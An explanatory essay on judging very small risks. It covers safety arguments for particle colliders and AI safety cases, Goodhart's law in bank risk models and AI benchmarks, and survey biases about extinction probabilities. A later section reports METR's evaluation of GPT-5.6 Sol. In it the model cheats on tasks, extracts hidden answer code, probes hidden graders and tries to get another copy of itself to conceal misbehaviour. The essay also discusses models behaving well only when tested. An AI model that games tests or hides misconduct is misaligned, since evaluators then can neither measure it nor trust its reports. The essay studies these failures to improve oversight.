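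Small doubts about each part of a long argument can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. AI developers and regulators are considering safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of one, an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor must be about 99.3% confident in every part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. At 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 70%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for claims about the future, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

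### Strange matter and black holes

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up in the United States, some people worried that it might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe and haven't destroyed the Moon or stars. One influential calculation based on this argument, which took about 30 steps, put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the published limit on the risk.

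The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out when the collider had been running for five years. The argument didn't account for the anthropic shadow, meaning that nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it might create black holes. Physicists expected any that formed to evaporate at once through a process called Hawking radiation, but critics questioned whether it was safe to assume this. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore built a safety argument in layers. Several physical theories imply rapid evaporation. If they are all wrong, a black hole that persisted would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would long ago have made charged black holes that stopped inside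 the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If black holes could both persist and lose their charge, they would either grow too slowly to be dangerous or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Such a small number makes no difference to a planner, because the risk from a flaw in the analysis could be far larger. Even if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a billion, their product would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

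The formula requires the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, which Ord and colleagues say is very hard to estimate. They instead ask how low it would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows an overall chance of disaster of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They see no good reason to assume it is that low, and conclude that the existing safety report should not be treated as the final assessment.

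Whether 0.15% is too optimistic depends on what counts as a flaw. Most rounding mistakes leave a conclusion intact, so anyone who takes P(not A) from general error rates should also use a low P(X|not A). If only flaws that destroy the whole safety argument count, P(X|not A) is higher, but P(not A) is much lower. The RHIC argument did have a gap, but the corrected limit on the risk was 2,000 times lower than the original. The LHC has since run for more than a decade without harm, but that is too short a record to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from none.

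Ord and colleagues accept that the correction may itself be wrong, as may any correction to it. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, and a 10% chance that they should use the corrected estimate of one in a million, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶. That is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the published figure. A second round of 90% doubt would remove most of the remaining correction. The regress is therefore harmless only if the doubts shrink from one round to the next. They probably should, because there is far more evidence that careful arguments sometimes fail than there is for any single safety argument.

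Ord and colleagues argue that the problem of no argument ever being certain does not make every act too dangerous to try. Dropping a pencil, they say, has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, and not dropping it is just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which tiny probabilities of enormous harm outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the problem is hardly relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

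### Correcting a high estimate

The same formula lowers an estimate if disaster is less likely when the argument fails than when it holds. Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. A planner thinks it has an even chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it isn't:

10% × 0.5 + 1% × 0.5 = 5.5%

Ord and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry. Their correction raises estimates only because they study arguments that a probability is extremely low, and almost any other estimate would be higher.

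Sceptics about AI risk often make the downward correction informally. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a common complaint that the arguments for catastrophe are "a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive" (they need several claims all to be true), and that such arguments are often wrong in unexpected ways. This is a fair reason to lower a high estimate, but it takes a great deal of doubt to make the risk negligible. If the argument for a 10% risk has an even chance of being sound, the corrected estimate is at least 5%, even if there is no other route to catastrophe. A planner would have to be at least 97.5% sure that the argument is unsound to get from 10% to roughly 0.25%, the risk below which the best level of spending in the economist Jones's model is zero.

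### Possibilities nobody has listed

An argument can be unsound because it omits a possibility. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book about decisions, describe a conservationist in 1920s Australia who is thinking of releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus, but never considers that it could become a pest itself. (The moth in the historical case eradicated the cactus, but other such releases ended badly.)

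Steele and Stefánsson distinguish between refining a list of possibilities and expanding it. In the city's table of accident losses, splitting the $2 billion row into explosions and chemical leaks would be a refinement. Adding a $20 billion accident would be an expansion, because it falls outside every existing row. The new row's probability must come from the old rows, and their relative odds may change. If the city finds that a $20 billion accident is possible because all its plants share one power supply, the $2 billion accident may also become more likely. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject the popular view that relative odds should always stay the same when people discover new possibilities.

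The city could prepare for such discoveries by adding a "none of the above" row. Suppose it gives this row a 0.1% chance per year, taken from the probability of a year without a loss. It still has to decide how large the unknown loss would be. At $2 billion, the row adds $2 million to the city's expected loss of $7.7 million a year. At $200 billion, it adds $200 million. The row also doesn't identify a cause, so the city can't tell which warning signs to look for or which safeguards would help.

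Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a category that covers every other way the world could be. They allow a narrower category of possibilities that a person suspects she has left out. Experience can help set its probability, since people have learned that new technologies and complex systems tend to bring surprises.

Engineers have some data on how much risk their models miss. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used a model built after the Space Shuttle's two fatal accidents to work out how dangerous earlier flights had been. The risk was about five times what a detailed model would have shown at the time before the 25th flight, on which the Challenger was lost, and about three times what one would have shown before the 87th. The accidents were caused by seals that failed in the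 cold and foam that struck the orbiter. Engineers already knew of both problems but had underestimated them. Benjamin and colleagues also found that, across 19 launch systems, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of launches over the long term.

These ratios are a poor guide to correcting very small estimates. Assessments made after the second accident put the chance of losing a Shuttle crew at between 1 in 90 and 1 in 61 per flight, which left limited room for the true risk to be higher. But when a model gives an estimate of one in a billion, an omission can make the true risk thousands of times higher.

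Steele and Stefánsson propose a consistency rule for people who expect to discover new possibilities. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might have after the discovery, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose a planner currently puts a risk at 2% but sees an even chance that research will reveal a new path to disaster and raise her estimate to 6%. If she otherwise expects to stay at 2%, she should already put the risk at 4%.

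Steele and Stefánsson also consider solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy maker might prefer to go ahead under every outcome she can list, yet refuse because she fears side effects that nobody has thought of. They show that her refusal can be consistent with maximising expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best probability-weighted outcome. But they infer from her refusal how bad she takes the unlisted outcomes to be, so the calculation can't help her decide whether to refuse.

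*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* argues that known possibilities barely constrain how to model unknown ones, so estimates should be severely imprecise. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* responds that possibilities go unlisted because computation is limited, so precise probabilities are still a natural fit. This response seems right for a planner who has overlooked a familiar hazard, but it is less convincing for the early industrialists, who lacked the scientific concepts needed to foresee global warming.

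### Independent arguments and averages of models

A planner can reduce P(not A) by finding further arguments that don't depend on the first. Suppose three safety arguments each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, all three arguments fail together 0.1% of the time. But if a shared assumption accounts for half of each 10%, they fail together about 5% of the time, and a fourth argument with the same assumption would barely lower that figure.

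The layers of the LHC argument are at least partly independent, because the last one relies on observations of stars instead of theories about evaporation. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. But repeating a calculation does little to expose a false belief that everyone shares. For example, scientists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years. If a model also predicts smaller and more common disasters, analysts can check those predictions against the record.

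When several models give different answers, analysts can run them all as an "ensemble" and average the results. Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models that made the observed data more likely:

P(X) = Σ P(X|Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ|data)

Here P(Mᵢ|data) is the probability that model *i* is the right one given the data. It is proportional to the model's initial weight times the probability of the data under that model. Suppose a planner initially trusts three models of a disaster equally, and then 20 years pass without the disaster.

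| Yearly risk in the model | Chance of 20 quiet years | Weight after 20 quiet years | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 51% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 82% | 43% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 12% | 6% | 0.63% |

The average yearly risk falls from 3.7% to 1.1%, and more than half of what remains comes from the model with the least weight. The planner's estimate therefore depends heavily on how much weight the most alarming model still gets. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so the weights are mostly a matter of judgement. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lets users choose their own weights. They can weigh a six-step argument by Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk at 5%, against broader considerations such as the poor record of past technological forecasts.

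That calculation also shows why the mean matters more than the median here. Treating each of Carlsmith's six inputs as uncertain lowers the median result from 5% to about 0.75%, but hardly changes the mean. A reader who looked only at the median would wrongly conclude that being less certain about the inputs reduces the risk.

Averaging fails when all the models leave out the same thing, because it divides the weight only among the models in the set. Ord and colleagues found that theoretical papers on black holes at the LHC had not treated the black holes as a hazard, mainly because they all assumed that Hawking radiation would make them evaporate. An average of those papers would have put the risk at about zero, however many the planner included. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* likewise warns against counting the arguments for a position on AI risk, since their assumptions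 overlap. Barrett and colleagues propose using a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities in a safety case, but models trained on similar text may well miss the same flaws.

A planner can reserve some weight for a model that nobody has thought of. But Bayesian averaging can't adjust this weight as evidence comes in, because no one can calculate how likely the evidence would be under a model that hasn't been specified.

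## How acting on a risk measure distorts it

Acting on a risk measure can change the risk itself or make the measure a less reliable guide to it. This can happen when banks trade on their risk estimates or AI developers train systems to do well on tests. An engineer's flood estimate, by contrast, has no effect on the rain. The distortion is known as Goodhart's law. It differs from model error because a measure may be accurate until people start to rely on it.

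Around 1970, British research found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy and variables such as output and prices. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quotes one researcher's conclusion that equations of this kind were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach to managing money, and over the next few years the equations forecast badly. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The new policy also changed how banks competed for business, so the old data no longer described the banking system.

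Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). He meant that a pattern in past behaviour may not survive an attempt to use it to control that behaviour. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later and is broader. *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that Goodhart, a central banker, was not against targets in general.

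### When many firms follow the same risk model

Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, extended Goodhart's law to finance, arguing that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it to control risk. Most such models assume that forecasts don't affect markets, just as they don't affect the weather. This is a reasonable approximation when traders follow different strategies and their trades roughly cancel out, but it fails when they all act on the same forecast.

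Suppose a bank caps the VaR of its holdings. For a given type of asset, VaR is roughly proportional to the size of the holding times its volatility, or how much its price typically moves. During the Russian financial crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40. A bank at its cap would have had to sell 60% of its holding to get back to the cap, because 40 × 0.4 = 16. One bank can do this without much effect on the price, but most large institutions used similar models and often similar limits. When they all sell, prices fall further, measured volatility rises again, and the banks have to sell still more.

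Daníelsson sees the same pattern in the stock market crash of 1987. Many investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of trading futures contracts to limit losses as prices fell. It had worked well in calm markets, but in the crash so many investors tried to make the same trades that the futures markets stopped functioning properly.

Neither episode is a clean test of the theory. Daníelsson acknowledges that banks have good reason to reduce their exposure in a crisis whatever the rules say, and that regulation played no direct role in 1987. We also can't know how much milder the 1998 crisis would have been without VaR limits. But both episodes involved similar models and forced sales, which are all the mechanism requires.

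A long calm can also make a risk model misleading. As Danielsson argued in *Perceived and actual risk* (2022), measured risk tends to fall while a price bubble grows, even though the danger of a crash is rising. A bank with a fixed VaR cap can then buy more of the asset, which inflates the bubble further.

### Moving losses past the measure

A bank can also reduce its reported risk without reducing its actual risk. Consider a bet with a 0.9% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99.1% chance of gaining $5. On average it loses about $4. Bank rules have commonly set VaR at the 1% level, which they call "99% VaR". The chance of any loss here is below 1%, so the bet's VaR shows no loss at all. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% of outcomes is

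(0.9% × $1,000 − 0.1% × $5) ÷ 1% = $899.50

Suppose the bank splits its stake equally between two independent bets of this kind. Losing the full $1,000 becomes far less likely, and expected shortfall drops to about $500. But the chance of losing at least one bet is 1.8%, so VaR rises from zero to almost $500. A trader with a VaR limit would therefore prefer to put everything on one bet.

Real banks can get a similar result by buying and selling options that make moderate losses smaller and extreme losses larger. Daníelsson describes one such trade, which lowers reported VaR but also lowers expected profit and increases downside risk. The rule would allow this trade because it limits only one point on the distribution.

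Supervisors compare a bank's reported VaR with its actual losses, but banks can game this check too. Under the Basel "traffic light" system, a bank stays in the green zone if its losses exceed its reported VaR on fewer than five days out of 250. A bank with a correct model expects 2.5 such days and has an 89% chance of being in the green zone. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, calculated how much a bank could understate its VaR while keeping roughly the same chance. If its losses have a tail exponent of 3, it can understate VaR by about 6%. It can understate VaR by more if the tail is fatter, so a bank that wants to report less risk has a reason to take on more extreme risk.

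### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that share the name "Goodhart's law". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them in terms of a proxy, which people measure, and a goal, which they care about.

*Regressional Goodhart* arises because the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal. Suppose a regulator ranks 1,000 chemical plants by inspection score and excuses the plant with the highest score from further visits. That plant is probably safer than average, but it probably also had a lucky inspection, so its true safety is likely to be closer to the average than its score is.

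In *extremal Goodhart*, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Investors often spread their money across countries because shares in different markets tend not to fall together. Daníelsson cites a correlation between US and German shares of only 8.6% when both markets were rising, but 52% when both were falling. A bank that borrows heavily because its spread of shares looks safe is mainly exposed to a crash, when the spread protects it least.

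The *causal* variant occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Factories with good maintenance may have fewer reported near misses and fewer serious accidents. If managers reward staff for reporting fewer near misses, staff will report fewer of them without having fewer accidents. Accidents may even rise, because the missing reports would have revealed faults that needed repair.

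In *adversarial Goodhart*, someone manipulates the proxy for their own ends, as when a trader hides a large loss beyond the 1% point. More data on past trades won't solve this problem, because the trader can study the updated measure and find what it misses.

A planner can correct for regressional Goodhart with ordinary statistics, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls it seemingly the easiest to beat. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the risk may change sharply just outside the observed range.

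### Choosing the system with the best safety score

The regressional case has a simple mathematical form. Let *V* be a system's true safety, *X* the error in a safety test, and *U* = *V* + *X* the score. If *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected true safety of a system with score *u* is

E[V | U = *u*] = *u* × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of true safety and error. If the variances are equal, half of an extreme score is real and the other half is luck. If the error variance is three times as large, only a quarter of the score is real. Choosing the highest scorer is still worthwhile, because the real part grows with the score. The planner only needs to discount it.

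This reassuring result depends on the shape of the error's distribution. In this invented example, true safety has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error has the same standard deviation, but its tail is either normal or a power law with an exponent of 3. The table gives the average true safety of the systems with the highest scores.

| Systems selected | Normal error | Power-law error |
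|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Best 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.07 |

With mild selection, thin-tailed and heavy-tailed test errors are hard to tell apart. As selection gets stronger, the true safety of the selected systems keeps rising if the errors are thin-tailed, but falls almost to the average if they are heavy-tailed. This is because very safe systems are so rare under a normal distribution that a huge score is much more likely to come from a huge test error.

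Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. As the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of whatever passes approaches the overall average, as if there had been no selection. The theorem requires the error to be independent of the true value, and the true value to have a finite average. The error must also be "subexponential", which roughly means that when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them probably accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, very high true values must be rarer than equally large errors, by a factor that grows faster than the score.

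They also proved that stronger selection raises the expected true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it and has a sufficiently thin tail.

The same reasoning applies to training, which in effect selects among a vast number of possible behaviours. Developers often train a language model to give answers that a second model, called a reward model, rates highly. They add a penalty for departing too far from the original model's behaviour, partly to limit the effect of errors in the ratings. Kwa and his co-authors show that this penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model behaves as before except that, once in a million answers, it produces nonsense that the reward model mistakenly rates at ten million. Its average reward rises by about 10, but its answers are no better. The penalty is tiny because the change is so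 rare, and it shrinks towards zero as the errors become rarer and more extreme. This part of their argument doesn't require the errors to be independent of the answers' true quality.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by sampling tens of thousands of texts and searching for texts with unusually high ratings. Most of the results were consistent with thin tails, though one was ambiguous and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. But thin tails alone don't ensure that a higher reward means better answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had found that, with small reward models, the quality of a model's answers eventually fell as training pushed its reward higher. This shouldn't happen if the errors were both thin-tailed and independent, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that they aren't independent.

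In one of their examples, a safety test is perfectly accurate for very safe and very dangerous systems but noisy for the mediocre ones in between. Its errors have thin tails and average zero at every level of safety. Yet only mediocre systems can score far above their true safety, so they get almost all of the highest scores, and selecting strongly for high scores yields no gain in safety.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Choosing the highest score would then be worse than choosing a lower one from the same group. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formal treatment that doesn't assume independence. Planners can't easily observe a test's errors in the far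 tail, and the table shows that checking ordinary scores would reveal little about them.

### AI benchmarks and danger thresholds

AI developers and regulators often rely on key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities used as evidence about a risk that can't be measured directly. A typical indicator is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. A developer might promise stronger safeguards once a system reaches a certain score on tasks related to cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for AI systems' ability to improve AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that laws such as the EU AI Act call for assessments of systemic risk but largely leave the method open. Developers therefore have considerable freedom to choose which indicators they use and how they run the tests.

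A developer's incentives can push a score up or down. A high score on a programming benchmark helps sell a product, while a high score on a test for dangerous abilities may delay its release. A developer could lower the second score without lying, by putting less effort into finding the instructions and tools that bring out the system's full ability.

Training toward a test can push the score up. Suppose a system can solve 40% of new problems but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 problems in a benchmark. It will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58%. It will therefore cross a 50% threshold even though its real ability is only 40%. That would be a false alarm if the test measures a dangerous ability, but false reassurance if it measures safe behaviour. A system can also get a high score without memorising answers. In one well-known case, researchers trained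 an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game, and it learned to score highly by going in circles without finishing the course.

If an AI system could reliably tell when it was being tested, and behaved well only then, it would pass the tests however often it failed outside them, and running more tests would not reveal the problem.

Gao and colleagues (2022) did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments, because the models were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure deliberately. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

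METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

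| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The choice of scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20. Counting cheating as failure understates the system's ability if it could also have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the system with solving problems it may have avoided. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. The best rule also depends on the risk being assessed. An employer wants to know whether the system can do the work, but a security planner has reason to worry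 about a system that is good at finding and exploiting faults.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems in software and research, and that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That seems a sensible use of the available evidence, but the judgement about a danger threshold therefore depended partly on the developer's own numbers and on the assumption that no sudden jump had occurred.

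METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report open cheating, OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. This was partly because OpenAI had avoided training the model against its "chain of thought", the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR also said it might become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern had some basis, since the incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reason about the test environment. A fall in detected misbehaviour could therefore mean that models are safer or that they are better at hiding what they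 do.

### Remedies and their costs

Held-out tests, which use problems that developers have not seen, are good at exposing scores inflated by luck or memorisation. In the earlier example with normal errors, the top-scoring 1 in 1,000 systems have an average score of about 4.8. On a fresh test with independent errors, their average would fall to 2.4, which is their average true safety. But once developers choose systems by their results on the fresh test, those scores become inflated too.

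Keeping test problems secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair or relevant. Danielsson and Zhou recommend that banks keep traders from learning how the internal risk controls work, but they point out that regulators can't do the same, because their rules for market risk are public. A capable AI system may also find out what testers are trying to hide. In some of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it.

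Using several indicators reduces the part of a score that is luck, as long as their errors are at least partly independent. If real differences account for half the variance in one test's scores, they account for 80% of the variance in the average of four equally noisy tests with independent errors. If half of each test's error variance comes from a shared flaw, such as a setting that the system can easily recognise as artificial, that share is only 62%. Adding more tests with the same flaw can't raise it above two-thirds.

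When errors have fat tails, averaging test results also protects poorly, because one enormous error can dominate the average. Requiring a system to pass every test is safer, since an unsafe system would need a large error on all of them to pass. But this also produces more false alarms. A safe system with a 5% chance of failing each of four independent tests will fail at least one about 19% of the time.

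A planner might instead cap the score so that no single error can count for much. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result they describe but can cause other problems. A share-trading AI system with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous. Capping is therefore risky when extreme outcomes matter most.

Independent evaluators are less likely than developers to pick the most flattering method. METR published all three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could see how much depended on the scoring rule. However, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and that there was an informal understanding that it covered only confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that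 depended on non-public information, so METR cautions against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also believes that a standard test before release can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring. More access would help, but it would also give outsiders more of a company's secrets.

Regulators can also change the measure, as the Basel Committee did when it moved from VaR to expected shortfall. This closes the loophole in the $1,000 bet. The new measure, though, is harder to estimate and to check against results. At the levels the Basel rules use, 97.5% for expected shortfall and 99% for VaR, Danielsson and Zhou calculate the ratio of the two variances in estimation error as

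4(α − 1) / 5(α − 2)

where α is the tail exponent. For the average US share in their data, with an exponent of 3.31, the variance is about 40% higher for expected shortfall. A measure that is harder to manipulate may thus be less precise even when everyone is honest.

Frequent changes to a risk measure also make it harder to compare results over time, and they allow abuse if the organisation under scrutiny controls them. In early 2012, JP Morgan changed how it calculated VaR for the unit that went on to lose $2 billion. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank did not mention the change when it first announced its results for that quarter. An AI developer that revised its own benchmarks after seeing the results would raise the same suspicion, even if it had good reasons. Running the old and new measures side by side for a while would preserve the comparison,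 but it would mean doing the work twice.

Some critics prefer a simpler rule, such as a minimum ratio of capital to assets, which Daníelsson suggested in 2001 might be the only workable option until risk models improved. Such a rule gives banks fewer ways to game a probability estimate, but it treats safe and dangerous loans alike, so a bank may respond by making more dangerous ones. It works best alongside a risk-based measure, because a bank that wants to hide risk then has to evade both.

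### Whether a model could describe extreme optimisation

Most of these remedies assume that people can watch a measure fail and then correct it, which may be impossible if the first serious failure is an existential catastrophe. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it far enough. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a formal model would need to include before anyone could use it to judge whether a typical argument for the hypothesis is sound.

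The paper illustrates its method with an imagined dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle the dispute, however precise it is, because it leaves out the motion in question. The paper applies the same test to each step of the argument about AI.

| Step in the argument | What a model must include | Example that lacks it |
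|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "harm" that are not basic elements of the model | A model in which an AI has two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| An imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that an AI can modify or dismantle almost entirely | A virtual conference hall made of fixed parts |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game |
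| A powerful AI could get round restrictions | At least one way round them, such as copying itself or acting through others | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. Finally, for a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find a strategy for each goal and show that it is close to the best possible. The real world meets every condition except this last one, which simple games and toy problems often meet while failing several others. Kovarik and colleagues found that each condition makes a model harder to analyse, and suggest that a model meeting them all may be too complex to solve. Experiments might not be a safe substitute, because they could require increasingly powerful AI. The danger could then be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

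They do not prove that a suitable model is impossible. Their conditions come from one version of the argument, and they expect similar conditions to apply to other versions but have not shown this. The hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. A planner would need to know how much optimisation is dangerous and how close real systems are to that level, and the hypothesis addresses neither question. Their conclusion is no reason to raise or lower an estimate of the risk, but it is a reason not to treat the lack of a convincing formal model as evidence of safety.

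Kovarik and colleagues do not rule out splitting the question into smaller problems that researchers could solve separately. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues may address one of these. It identifies conditions under which pursuing an imperfect measure yields no real gain, and researchers can look for those conditions in existing reward models. But in the theorem's worst case, the outcome is no better or worse than if nobody had optimised. An argument that extinction would follow still needs the steps about disruption and failed restrictions, which are the hardest to put into a solvable model.

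## How people misjudge small probabilities

When records and models can't provide a probability, planners have to ask people how likely a disaster is, and the answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

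With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. In a model by the economist Jones, a 2% risk from AI would justify enormous spending on prevention, while a 1 in 30 million risk would justify none.

FRI changed both the wording and the examples at once. To separate their effects, it would need four groups, with each wording tried both with and without the rare examples. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described a partial test in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Their number came from the list, perhaps because they had no idea how small the risk was or because they wanted to say "as low as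 possible".

The result may not carry over to experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) tournament on existential risk, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, with the public's 5% in between. At the time of the interview, FRI had not yet tried the second version of the question on either group. In the comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee writing in a personal capacity expected a weaker effect, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter replied that the public's answers had moved so far that even a much weaker effect could cut the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. Both points are reasonable, and only trying the second version on both groups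 would show which is right.

### Anchors and compressed answers

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65.

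A percentage scale can also anchor people's estimates. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is 300,000 times as high as 1 in 30 million. Karger also recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at "maybe like 15%". She apparently meant the risk was low, but a planner who entered 15% in a risk model would treat it as an emergency.

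Even without an anchor, people's answers vary less than the true probabilities do. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, discusses a survey that asked Americans to guess what share of adults are transgender, have a passport or own a car. As a former mathematical psychologist, Navarro considers it entirely predictable that people will greatly overestimate the small shares and underestimate the large ones. *Cognitive Uncertainty* reports similar insensitivity in choices between gambles and in people's expectations about the economy, and links it to their uncertainty about what the best answer is. In a simple version of this idea, an unsure person mixes the true probability with a default of 50%:

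stated probability = 0.9 × true probability + 0.1 × 50%

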